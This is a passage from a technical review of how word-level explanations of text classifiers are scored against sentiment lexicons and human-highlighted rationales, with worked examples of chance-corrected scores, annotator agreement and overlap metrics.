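where C is the ceiling and H_j is the hit rate of method j on the same texts with the same lexicon. For fear, StyLEx's score means that C is at least 0.8043, so missing words can account for at most 20 of the 84 points by which integrated gradients fell short of 100. Among the tweets that do contain a fear word, integrated gradients picked one in at most 15.78/80.43, or about 20 per cent. In four out of five cases the word was there and the method ranked it too low.

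StyLEx averaged 56.70 per cent over the styles, so the average ceiling must be at least that high. Missing words therefore can't fully explain why integrated gradients averaged only 37.01. They could fully explain StyLEx's score if it found a listed word in every text that had one. But the ceiling may instead be near 100, in which case StyLEx missed listed words in many texts. Hayati and colleagues don't report the ceilings, so their scores are compatible with either possibility.

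The highest possible score probably differs a lot between emotions. Inoshita and colleagues say gratitude, love and sadness have explicit markers such as "thank" and "love", whereas approval and realization depend on what the writer meant in context. A raw hit rate will therefore tend to be higher for emotions with explicit markers, even if the explanations are equally good for all emotions.

### A score corrected for chance and coverage

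A hit rate H is easier to interpret next to the chance level R and the ceiling C. The corrected score puts the three together:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{H-R}{C-R}$$

The adjusted score is 0 for explanations that do no better than random words, negative for those that do worse, and 1 for those that find a lexicon word in every text that has one. In an invented example with a hit rate of 0.45, a chance level of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.60, the score is (0.45 − 0.25)/(0.60 − 0.25), or 0.57.

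The formula is the usual correction for chance, applied to the texts where a hit is possible. Texts without a lexicon word can't produce a hit for the explanation or for random words, so we can leave them out. In the remaining 60 per cent of texts, the explanation scores 0.45/0.60, or 75 per cent, and random words score 0.25/0.60, or 42 per cent. The explanation scores 33 points above random words, out of a possible 58, which again gives 0.57.

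Correcting for chance and the ceiling can reverse a comparison between datasets. Suppose the same method scores 0.70 on a second dataset, where chance is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95. The raw score is much higher than the 0.45 on the first dataset because the second has more listed words, but the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.55)/(0.95 − 0.55), or about 0.38.

The ceiling for the fear tweets is unknown, but we can try a plausible value. If 90 per cent of them contained a fear word, and each of those tweets had 20 words, including two fear words, then keeping six words would give a chance level of 0.47. StyLEx would get 0.78 and integrated gradients −0.72. StyLEx's own score shouldn't be used as the ceiling, because the best method in any comparison would then automatically get 1.

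The corrected score becomes unstable when the ceiling C is close to the random hit rate R. Suppose each text that contains lexicon words has three of them among its 20 words. An explanation of ten random words then hits 89 per cent of these texts. If C is 0.95, R is about 0.85, and a change of one point in the raw hit rate moves the corrected score by about ten points. Shorter explanations avoid most of this problem.

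A correction of this kind accounts for texts that contain no listed word and for chance matches, but not for words whose meaning changes between domains. The fridge review counts towards the ceiling because it contains "cold", and an explanation that picks "cold" raises the corrected score as well as the raw one.

### Search terms and built-in matches

The way researchers gather texts can produce the opposite bias. Offensive or frightened tweets are uncommon, so to find enough of them, researchers may search for words they often contain. If the search terms are also in the lexicon, nearly every text in the dataset has a listed word, and the ceiling approaches 100 per cent.

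In the same invented case, the method finds a listed word in 75 per cent of the texts that have one. It scores 45 per cent on a random sample of joyful tweets, where 60 per cent have a joy word, but 75 per cent on a sample collected by searching for joy words. The corrected score is 0.57 on both samples if the number of listed words in each covered text is the same, so the correction removes this part of the bias.

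The search terms used to collect tweets can affect the classifier. If the collectors searched for joy words to find joyful tweets and took the other tweets from elsewhere, the search terms are the easiest cue to learn. The classifier relies on them, the explanation highlights them and the lexicon contains them. The explanation may even be faithful, but its agreement with the lexicon results from the collectors' choice of search terms and might disappear on tweets that express joy in other ways. If the collectors used the same search for all the tweets, the search terms occur in both classes and separate them less well, so a good classifier has to use other words too.

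The Tweet Emotion Corpus is an extreme example of a built-in match. It contains 21,051 tweets found by searching for hashtags that are emotion words, and each tweet's hashtag serves as its label. If the hashtags stay in the text, an explanation can count as a match just by highlighting the label. Öhman and Mohammad removed them and checked how well the remaining words, scored with a lexicon, separated joy from the negative emotions. Removing the hashtags had taken out most of the obvious lexical evidence, and a randomly chosen joyful tweet scored as more positive than a randomly chosen negative one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

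The offensive tweets that Hayati and colleagues used come from a dataset that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. Of the 20,680 training tweets, 82 per cent count as offensive, a share no random sample of Twitter would have, so the collectors must have selected for offensive language, very probably by searching for offensive terms. That would help explain why both methods scored close to 90 per cent. Hayati and colleagues suggest that the scores are high because people use more offensive words on social media, but the emotion tweets also come from social media and have much lower scores.

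Still, the high scores may not be due to a word search, since people who write offensive tweets tend to swear anyway. The tweets that annotators judged inoffensive would be a better test. If nearly all of those also contain a term from the offensive list, the search is the likely reason.

The case for the emotion tweets, from the 2018 SemEval competition, is less clear. The high ceiling for fear would be expected if the organisers had searched for fear words, but the scores for the other emotions don't suggest equally high ceilings. Saif Mohammad helped to create both this dataset and the NRC lexicon, so any search terms could easily overlap with the lexicon's entries. To measure the effect of such an overlap, one can delete the search terms from the lexicon and score again; if most of the hits disappear, they came from the search.

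### How often words change their meaning

Financial reports are a well-known example of words changing meaning between domains. As Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) recount in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in 2011 that general sentiment lexicons performed very poorly on financial text, and a finance lexicon had to be built by hand. The title of Loughran and McDonald's article, "When is a liability not a liability?", refers to one such word. "Liability" is usually negative in everyday speech, but in accounting it is a standard balance-sheet term that applies to healthy companies too. An explanation that picks "liability" in a pessimistic annual report would match a general list of negative words even if the word had nothing to do with the report's pessimism.

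Communities on the same website can differ in a similar way. Hamilton and colleagues estimated the sentiment of words in 250 communities on Reddit. "Soft" is positive in a community for women's perspectives and negative in one about sports, while "crazy" and "insane" are negative in the women's community and positive in the sports one. They also measured the correlation between communities' rankings of their most emotional words, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The women's community had a correlation of 0.41 with the sports community and 0.58 with a men's community that often attacks it. So a shared subject seems to affect the meaning of words more than shared opinions do, and a lexicon that suits one part of a website may not suit another.

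Hamilton and colleagues estimate that over 5 per cent of positive and negative English words switched from one to the other in 150 years. "Terrific", for example, used to be negative. Counting changes to and from neutral, they estimate that over 25 per cent of all words changed label. But the algorithm behind these figures makes mistakes. When Hamilton and colleagues used modern texts from the same historical collection to sort words into positive, neutral and negative, the F1 score against a standard lexicon was only 53 per cent. Some of the apparent changes, especially those involving neutral, must be errors.

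Few words may flip sentiment within a domain, but they can cause many errors if they are common. Wang and colleagues' method proposed 20 flipped words for each of four domains, and two people who knew the domains confirmed 54 of the 80. Correcting only the confirmed words raised the average accuracy of a simple classifier, which adds up the values of the sentiment words in a sentence, from 61.35 to 79.33 per cent. On film tweets, accuracy rose from 56.72 to 84.91 per cent. The gain over all sentences would be much smaller, because each of the 925 test sentences contained at least one word that some method had correctly flagged. But these are the sentences in which the wrong explanations score well when words are looked up in a lexicon.

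Öhman and Mohammad measured how context affects individual readers' judgements of words. They chose 50 English words and showed each one to university students first alone and later in two different sentences. The students marked the emotions they associated with the word on a wheel and judged it positive, negative, both or neither. The comparison used 1,617 pairs of judgements from 29 students, with each pair made by the same person about the same word. For four of the words, the sentences were meant to preserve the ordinary reading, so those pairs show how much people's judgements change even without a change in meaning.

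| What changed between the word alone and the word in a sentence | All pairs | Control words |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of positive, negative, both or neither | 56.8% | 19.9% |
| Strongest emotion | 70.4% | 55.3% |

The difference is large for positive and negative. For the strongest emotion, the 70.4 per cent is much less striking next to the controls, where people chose a different emotion more than half the time even though the sentence wasn't supposed to change anything. This is still a problem for emotion lexicons, because it suggests that the strongest emotion a person assigns to a word is unstable to begin with. Öhman and Mohammad picked words that they expected to be sensitive to context, so the percentages are a poor guide to the average word.

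The students also called fewer words both positive and negative when they saw them in context. They did so in 23.2 per cent of judgements when the word stood alone and in 8.9 per cent when it was in a sentence. Words that changed from "both" to one side became positive about as often as negative. If a lexicon lists such a word as both, the word counts towards the score in positive and negative texts alike, even where readers see it as having only the opposite sentiment.

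### What the remedies cost

The remedy is a lexicon for the domain, which takes time and money whether experts write it, as happened in finance, or crowd workers label the words again. Hamilton and colleagues add that outsiders may not understand an obscure forum's usage well enough to label its words.

Their alternative, SentProp, needs no labelled texts. It computes a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in the domain's texts, and links each word to the words with the most similar vectors. It then starts random walks from about ten words that are safely positive and about ten that are safely negative. A word gets a positive score if walks from the positive words reach it more often than walks from the negative words. Repeating this 50 times with seven words from each set shows how much the scores depend on the starting words.

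SentProp did well with about 20 million words of financial documents, ranking words that the handmade finance lexicon lists as positive above those it lists as negative 91.6 per cent of the time. But Hamilton and colleagues designed the method for collections of around ten million words. At 20 words each, the 6,838 emotion tweets come to only about 140,000, so one would have to find many more tweets of the same kind. The scores also run only from negative to positive, with no separate lists for fear or disgust.

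SentProp produces noisy lexicons. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their reviews, the resulting lexicons were about twice the size of the general one and listed "product" as a positive word. A worse problem for scoring explanations is that "door" may get a negative score if buyers mostly complain about doors, and a classifier trained on the same reviews may learn the same association. An explanation that includes "door" then matches the lexicon even though no person judged the word to be negative. Agreement with such a lexicon partly reflects the similar texts that both programs learned from, rather than how plausible people would find the explanation.

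Wang and colleagues' own method is safer in this respect because it only corrects words that are already in the general lexicon. It collects pairs such as "efficient and quiet" or "powerful but noisy", on the assumption that "and" usually joins words of the same sentiment and "but" words of opposite sentiment. If "and" often joins "crush" to positive words, the value of "crush" shifts towards positive. The method relies on most words in the lexicon being right for the domain, and it can't add slang. About a third of its top 20 suggestions were wrong, so someone has to check them.

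Using several lexicons at once takes little effort and raises the highest achievable score, but it also raises the chance level. If a 20-word text has one listed word and a second lexicon adds two more, the chance that six random words include at least one listed word rises from 30 to 68 per cent. Adding a lexicon also doesn't correct the wrong entries in an old one. Wang and colleagues got 75.40 per cent accuracy with SentProp's lexicons alone, but only 73.13 per cent after adding them to the uncorrected general lexicon. When they corrected the general lexicon first, the combination reached 80.03 per cent. Reporting a separate score for each lexicon is more informative than merging the lexicons. If the ranking of two methods changes with the lexicon, the comparison is not robust enough to support a conclusion.

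Context-sensitive matching would decide, for each occurrence, whether a word expresses the emotion in that text. A part-of-speech tagger can separate the verb "console" from the piece of furniture, but it can't help with "crush", which is a verb in both good and bad reviews. A language model could judge the whole sentence, but its own errors would then affect the score. Inoshita and colleagues used four small language models to identify the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments and compared the results with people's answers. The correlations were between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.25 to 0.34 for fear and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. The sample contained more disputed comments than usual, which lowers the figures, and larger models may do better. Even so, these models agreed with people mainly on emotions with obvious vocabulary, where a plain look-up already works fairly well. A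 trained emotion classifier had the same difficulty with Keeman's stories. It rated the emotional versions as more emotional than the neutral ones, but it identified the right emotion in only 5.2 per cent of the emotional versions, against 82.5 per cent of texts with explicit emotion words. Some of that failure may come from mapping eight target emotions onto the classifier's seven classes.

It takes less work to have a person read, for each method, 100 randomly chosen texts that counted as hits and judge whether the listed word expresses the emotion there. The estimated share of genuine hits has a standard error of at most five percentage points. If 60 of the 100 hits are genuine, about 27 points of a 45 per cent hit rate reflect real agreement. If people were to read every text, they could mark the important words directly, and the lexicon would not be needed.

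## How human rationales are collected and how far annotators agree

Human rationales avoid the main weakness of a lexicon, because annotators see each word in context. But two people who give a text the same label often mark different words, so researchers have to decide whose selection an explanation should match.

### Enough evidence or all of it

Suppose an annotator has to justify the label joy for "The football match was dull but the crowd was wonderful". If she only needs to mark enough words to support the label, she can mark just "wonderful". If she has to mark all the evidence, she will probably add "crowd", and perhaps "but", which signals that the praise outweighs the complaint.

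Projects differ in how much evidence they ask annotators to mark. In their survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) quote one team that told annotators to highlight "ALL" the words indicating a sentiment, and another that wanted convincing support but didn't expect annotators to "go out of their way to mark everything". Very few projects explicitly ask annotators to mark everything.

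Exhaustive rationales cover much more of the text than ordinary ones. For the ERASER collection, DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some texts that already had ordinary rationales. In film reviews, the ordinary rationales covered 7.45 per cent of the text and the exhaustive ones 19.10 per cent. In reports of clinical trials, the figures were 1.38 and 4.47 per cent. The ordinary and exhaustive figures come from different sets of documents, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the ordinary rationales are an incomplete version of the exhaustive ones, an explanation that found every relevant word in a film review would have a precision of only about 39 per cent against them. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore suggest relying on recall when the explanation is exhaustive and the human rationale isn't, and on precision in the opposite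 case.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how instructions affect annotations. They took 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, told workers the right label or answer, and had three workers mark each text under each of seven instructions. Four instructions were vague requests for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added sample annotations, which marked either a few key words or whole phrases. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

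Swapping one vague wording for another had no consistent effect, but the other instructions changed what workers marked. In the film sentences, they marked 21 per cent of the words under the removal instruction and 45 per cent after seeing the whole-phrase samples. Agreement was highest under the removal instruction, and samples did not improve it. Most of the agreement results did not hold for the common-sense questions, so the case for precise instructions is stronger for film reviews than in general.

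Chiang and Lee then compared five attribution methods with each set of film rationales. Integrated gradients agreed best with the removal rationales, scoring 0.47 on a scale corrected for chance. With the whole-phrase rationales, it scored 0.34, below plain gradients at 0.41. A researcher could therefore change which method ranks first by changing the instruction to workers. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the experiment used only 100 texts. Each method also selected about as many words as the workers had marked, so the length of the explanations changed along with the rationales.

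### Combining several people's highlights

Most collections have two or three annotators per text, but the usual scores need a single standard. Muscato and colleagues print the three sets of highlights for a post from HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts, that insults people who favour immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. Their highlights can be combined in three ways:

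| Words | Marked by | Majority vote | Union | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 of 3 | in | in | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 of 3 | in | in | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 of 3 | out | in | 0.33 |

A majority vote keeps six words and the union keeps nine. The union suits explanations that select many words, but a single careless annotator can add anything to it. The majority vote prevents this, but it also drops words that one person had a good reason to mark. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", which makes sense because an insult is enough to make a post offensive, while hate speech depends more on which group the writer attacks. The words that the majority vote keeps therefore depend partly on which labels the annotators chose.

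Graded scores record the share of annotators who marked each word, although three annotators allow only four values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1). Hayati and colleagues used a signed version in their 2021 dataset, Hummingbird. Each annotator's mark counts as 1 if they saw the word as a cue for the style, −1 if they saw it as a cue for the opposite (such as rudeness when the style is politeness), and 0 otherwise. A word's score is the average of these marks.

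With two annotators, a majority vote ties on every word that only one of them marks, because the word's average is exactly 0.5. The standard then contains either every word that at least one annotator marked or only the words that both marked, depending on how the program handles ties.

### The main collections

Hummingbird has 500 texts and covers eight styles: politeness, sentiment, offensiveness, anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness. Hayati and colleagues chose texts to which their BERT classifiers gave strong and varied style scores, so the style cues are probably clearer than in ordinary text. They hired 622 workers in the United States through Prolific, a recruitment website. The workers said which styles they saw in a text and highlighted the words that made them think so. Three workers annotated each pair of text and style.

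ERASER combines seven datasets for different tasks. In Movie Reviews, annotators marked phrases that show whether a review is positive or negative. CoS-E contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, and e-SNLI contains sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply or contradict the second. In the other four datasets, the average text length ranges from about 300 to 4,800 words, and the rationales are mostly whole sentences or passages.

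Muscato and colleagues used two hate speech collections, HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateXplain has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. HateBRXplain has about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not.

The agreement figures in the table are for the marked words, not the labels. Kappa is Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of marks. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows any number of annotators. For both, 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

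| Collection | Task | Size | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | eight styles | 500 | 27.7% |
| Evidence Inference (ERASER) | effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 9,889 | not measured |
| BoolQ (ERASER) | yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | about 10,700 | kappa 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews (ERASER) | positive or negative | 2,000 | kappa 0.71 |
| FEVER (ERASER) | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | kappa 0.85 |
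| MultiRC (ERASER) | whether an answer about a passage is right | 32,091 | kappa 0.73 |
| CoS-E (ERASER) | common-sense questions | 10,917 | kappa 0.62 |
| e-SNLI (ERASER) | relation between two sentences | 568,939 | kappa 0.74 |
| HateXplain | hate speech, offensive or normal | about 20,000 | alpha 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | offensive or not | about 7,000 | alpha 0.62 |

Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one medical professional marked each document exhaustively. DeYoung and colleagues considered one annotator per document appropriate because the annotators were experts.

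### How to read the agreement figures

Hummingbird's annotators agreed on 73.2 per cent of labels but only 27.7 per cent of words. The contrast is probably less stark than it looks, because neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. For example, only 16.4 per cent of the texts received the label fear. Two workers who each chose that label at random that often would agree 73 per cent of the time, mostly by both saying no. The reported agreement for fear, assuming it is an average over pairs of workers, is only slightly higher, at 76.1 per cent. The percentage for words presumably leaves out words that nobody marked, since otherwise most of each text would count as agreement. Still, 27.7 per cent is low, and Hayati and colleagues warn of "huge variation" in the words and of possibly unreliable annotators.

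ERASER's kappas look far better, and DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement substantial or better throughout. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, however, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. We can work out how much this helps. Kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of words on which two sets of marks agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose three people each mark a random fifth of the words, independently of each other. At least two of them will have marked 10.4 per cent of the words, so that is the size of the majority rationale. One person's marks agree with it on 84 per cent of the words, while the expected share is about 74 per cent. Kappa comes out at 0.39, although no two of these people agree more than chance would produce. The e-SNLI annotators surely agree much better than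 that, but part of their 0.74 is agreement with themselves.

The Movie Reviews figures show the same effect. Two people marked each review, and against the majority their average recall was 0.989 and their average precision 0.693. If "majority" meant that both had marked a word, recall was bound to be near 1, because each person marked every word that both marked, and only precision is informative. On that reading, about 69 per cent of the words one person marked were also marked by the other, which is good agreement but less impressive than the reported F1 of 0.80.

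Agreement also depends on the size of the marked units. Two FEVER annotators who choose the same sentence agree on about 30 words, whereas Hummingbird's workers had to agree word by word. FEVER's kappa of 0.85 also comes from only 24 documents. CoS-E is a better guide to agreement on words, since members of the ERASER team marked 100 questions themselves and compared the result with the existing rationales, getting a kappa of 0.62 that doesn't include any self-agreement.

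In HateXplain, annotators agreed slightly more on words than on labels. Muscato and colleagues give an alpha of 0.42 for the labels, and *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the collection, gives 0.46, both below the 0.49 for rationales. This may be because annotators often disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive but mark the same words either way. In the post about immigration, all three marked the same four words despite their different labels. HateBRXplain, which has only two labels, shows the more familiar pattern of higher agreement on labels (an alpha of 0.75) than on rationales (0.62).

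### What disagreement does to a score

Muscato and colleagues also measured the annotators' average intersection-over-union, which is the number of words that two people both marked divided by the number that either marked. They report 0.35 and 0.67, but they name HateBRXplain twice in that sentence and never mention HateXplain. The 0.35 very probably belongs to HateXplain, which comes first in the rest of the paper and has the lower alpha. As a rough check, if two people each mark a fifth of the words, an overlap of 0.35 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40, and an overlap of 0.67 to about 0.75. The reported alphas, 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, fit this assignment much better than the reverse.

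When two HateXplain annotators mark ten different words between them, they typically agree on three or four of those words. The majority rationale is therefore a compromise, and an explanation that matches it perfectly may still differ from what each annotator would have chosen. Since annotators don't come close to matching each other perfectly, there is no obvious reason to require a perfect match from a model.

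But 0.35 isn't a ceiling either, because an explanation can agree with the annotators better than they agree with each other. In the post about immigration, the annotators' average overlap with each other is 0.61, while an explanation consisting of the six words in the majority rationale would have an average overlap of 0.80 with them. This doesn't make it better than a human explanation, since a compromise between several people is naturally closer to each of them than they are to one another. A fair human benchmark has to compare people and explanations in the same way, for example by scoring both against one annotator at a time.

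Chiang and Lee dealt with disagreement by comparing an explanation with each of the three annotators' rationales and keeping the highest agreement score. An explanation therefore gets full credit for matching any one annotator. This seems right when several answers are legitimate, but it also rewards matching the least careful annotator, and taking the highest of three scores tends to raise the result by chance.

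The average overlap of 0.35 is not comparable to an IOU-F1 score, which counts an explanation as a match only if its overlap passes a threshold, usually 0.5. An average of 0.35 would give an IOU-F1 of 0 if every text had an overlap of 0.35, but 0.5 if half the texts had an overlap of 0.6 and the other half 0.1.

### Careless annotators and different backgrounds

Some disagreement comes from careless work. Before comparing instructions, Chiang and Lee recruited workers on Mechanical Turk with different approval rates (the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted). Among workers with a rate above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the annotations of common-sense questions had no marked words, although Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject these. Among workers with a rate above 95 per cent, the share was 1.7 per cent. Some workers in that group,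 and some with the website's "Master" qualification, still marked only the first word or marked words at random. Chiang and Lee ended up selecting workers by hand.

Users of existing collections can rarely check for such problems. According to Chiang and Lee, the three ERASER datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues collected new annotations come with information about the workers but no detailed instructions. For the other four datasets, the original papers include the instructions but not the workers' qualifications.

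Wrong labels can also lead to wrong rationales. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 HateXplain test posts, out of 1,922, on which a new model disagreed with the official label. Two researchers judged 335 of these labels to be problematic, including some posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they may have been inclined to side with the model, and they could not find wrong labels that the model had reproduced. But if even half of their judgements are right, the problem is serious for rationales, because a post labelled normal usually has no marked words. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech collection, every word of a non-hateful post counts as unmarked. An explanation that picks out the derogatory word in a post wrongly labelled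 as non-hateful would then get no credit for it.

When agreement was low, *X-MuTeST* gave its three annotators more guidance and had them mark the posts again, which raised agreement. Such coaching removes misunderstandings, but it can also teach annotators to mark what the guidelines favour. Higher agreement among coached annotators isn't necessarily an improvement if the aim is to measure what ordinary readers find convincing.

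Careful annotators may also disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention a study of legal documents in which some annotators reasoned "holistically" and others marked the bare minimum. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023), which they also cite, found systematic differences between the rationales of different demographic groups. A majority vote can erase these differences. If two of a post's three annotators come from one group and the third from another, a word that only the third recognises as a slur is left out of the standard. Explanations then score well for matching the reasons of whichever group supplied more annotators.

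For these reasons, Muscato and colleagues argue that variation in rationales should be kept as information rather than removed as noise. They add that using a single majority view may silence the people best placed to notice subtle hate speech. Their small study suggests that the disagreement doesn't come only from the task of highlighting. Five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated a model's highlighted words for 40 HateXplain posts on a scale from 1 to 5. For a post that openly called its targets dogs and terrorists, four gave the highlights 4 for plausibility and one gave 3. For a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two gave 4 and the others gave 3, 2 and 1.

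The argument for keeping variation is persuasive for hate speech, but graded scores preserve mistakes as well as minority views. Muscato and colleagues accept that some of the variation comes from errors and unreliable annotators. With three anonymous workers per post, a word that only one of them marks gets a score of 0.33, whether that worker understood a coded insult or clicked on the wrong word. To tell these cases apart, researchers need more annotators per text and a record of their backgrounds, so they can see whether people from the same group keep marking the same words.

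## Scoring an explanation against human rationales

Once each text has a human rationale, a program can compare the explanation's words with the words people marked. The common scores measure different things, as the football sentence shows. Its rationale is {crowd, wonderful}. Explanation A is football, crowd, wonderful, and explanation B is football, match, crowd, with "wonderful" in fourth place.

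### Scores for a short list

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If T is the set of k words in the explanation and R the set of m words in the rationale, it simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|T\cap R|}{k+m}$$

A includes both rationale words among its three, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(3 + 2), or 0.80. B includes only one rationale word, "crowd", and scores 0.40. Three random words contain 0.6 rationale words on average, which gives an expected F1 of 0.24. Both explanations include "football", which made them hits on the joy lexicon but lowers their F1 here because it isn't a rationale word.

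Intersection-over-union (IOU), which Muscato and colleagues used to measure overlap between annotators, is calculated here between T and R. A scores 2/3, or 0.67, and B scores 1/4, or 0.25. With the usual threshold of 0.5, only A counts as a match. For two sets of words, IOU equals F1/(2 − F1), so both scores always rank explanations of the same text in the same order. An IOU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of two-thirds. The threshold discards a lot of detail, since an explanation with an F1 of 0.65 counts the same as one with no correct words.

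### Scores for a full ranking

Token F1 and IOU need a cut-off, and neither depends on the order of the words above it. In *ferret*, a paper describing a software toolkit for comparing attribution methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for adding a score based on the ranking.

Average precision, the simplest such score, is the mean of the precision values at each rationale word's position in the ranking. In A, "crowd" is second and "wonderful" third, so the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3 and the average is 0.58. In B, the two words are third and fourth, so the precisions are 1/3 and 2/4 and the average is 0.42. If "football" came third in A instead of first, average precision would rise to 1, but token F1 would still be 0.80. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all texts.

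AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is nearly the same as average precision. The program draws the curve by lowering a threshold through the words' scores and plotting precision against recall at each step. Average precision is a common way to calculate the area under it, but programs that join the points with straight lines get slightly different values.

Random rankings do surprisingly well on short texts. For n words of which m are in the rationale, the expected average precision of a random ranking is

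$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n+\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right],\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

For the football sentence this is 0.37, so B's 0.42 is hardly better than chance. In long texts the value approaches the share of words that annotators marked.

| Score | Explanation A | Explanation B | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Intersection-over-union | 0.67 (match) | 0.25 (no match) | 0.16 |
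| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Pearson's r takes the sizes of the scores into account as well as their order. If x is a word's attribution score and y its human score, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over all the words. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls as the other rises. It needs a number for every word but no cut-off, and it can make use of graded human scores such as those in Hummingbird.

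A single word with an extreme attribution score can have a large effect on r, the correlation with the rationale. Suppose that A's attribution scores are 0.5 for "football", 0.4 for "crowd", 0.35 for "wonderful" and 0 for the rest. Then r is 0.64. If "football" gets 0.9 instead, r falls to 0.37, while all the scores in the table stay the same.

### Words or spans

DeYoung and colleagues defined IOU for spans, which are runs of consecutive words. In ERASER, a predicted span counts as a match if its overlap with any human span exceeds 0.5, and the F1 score comes from the number of matches. In the football sentence, "was" separates "crowd" from "wonderful", so they are separate spans. Two of A's three spans match, so its IOU-F1 is 0.80. B has two spans, "football match" and "crowd", and one of them matches, so its IOU-F1 is 0.50.

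The scores are much lower if the annotator highlights the phrase "the crowd was wonderful". A still contains two of the four marked words, for a token F1 of 0.57. But each of the two covers only a quarter of the phrase, so neither counts as a match and the IOU-F1 is 0.

Later software doesn't always follow ERASER. Attanasio and colleagues compute the overlap between the two sets of words, without spans or a threshold, so A scores 0.40 for the phrase. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, another toolkit, keep the 50 per cent threshold, but their description mentions only rationales, not spans. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use spans but no threshold. They find the best overlap for each predicted span and each human span, average these for precision and recall, and combine the two into an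 F1 score, which is 0.20 for A. The same explanation thus scores 0, 0.20 or 0.40 against the same rationale, and all three papers would report the result under a name containing "IOU".

### The effect of length

The number of words an explanation keeps can decide whether two explanations look different at all:

| Words kept (k) | Token F1 of A | Token F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
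| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

When k is 4 or more, both explanations contain the whole rationale, and each additional word lowers the score. At k = 4, the intersection-over-union of the word sets is exactly 0.5, so the outcome depends on whether the program requires "more than" 0.5, as ERASER does, or "at least" 0.5.

The rationale's length matters as much. With k words in the explanation and m in the rationale, token F1 can't exceed 2 min(k, m)/(k + m). A's 0.80 is therefore the highest score any three-word explanation could get against this rationale. If the annotator had marked only "wonderful", A's score would fall to 0.50, again the highest possible. If she had also marked "but", A would score 0.67 out of a possible 1.

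Researchers choose k, the number of words taken as the explanation, in different ways. Attanasio and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. This is simple, but it lowers the maximum score for texts with unusually short or long rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß report one token F1 score for which k equals the length of each text's own rationale. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, a perfect explanation scores 1, and randomly chosen words score, on average, the share of the text that annotators marked. However, setting k this way requires the human rationale, which a user of the explanation wouldn't have.

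They also report a version that averages token F1 over 19 cut-offs, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words. This avoids choosing a single k, but even a perfect ranking gets a mediocre score because most cut-offs select too few or too many words. If annotators marked 30 per cent of the words, a perfect ranking would average about 0.67.

### How well attribution methods agree with people

Hayati and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of this kind in 2021, when they built Hummingbird. They computed a BERT classifier's word importance with a variant of integrated gradients and correlated it with the human scores across the vocabulary. The correlations were 0.288 for joy and 0.273 for sentiment, which they identify as easier styles. At 0.288, the human scores account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in BERT's, but the correlation was still higher than that of a baseline that used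 only how often words appeared in texts with the style.

Part of the disagreement was noise from rare words. For offensiveness, r rose from 0.088 to 0.224 when Hayati and colleagues considered only words that appear more often. Other disagreements look more systematic. For joy, BERT gave high importance scores to words such as "movies", "documentary" and "baseball", which people did not consider important, and low scores to "congrats" and "smile", which people had marked.

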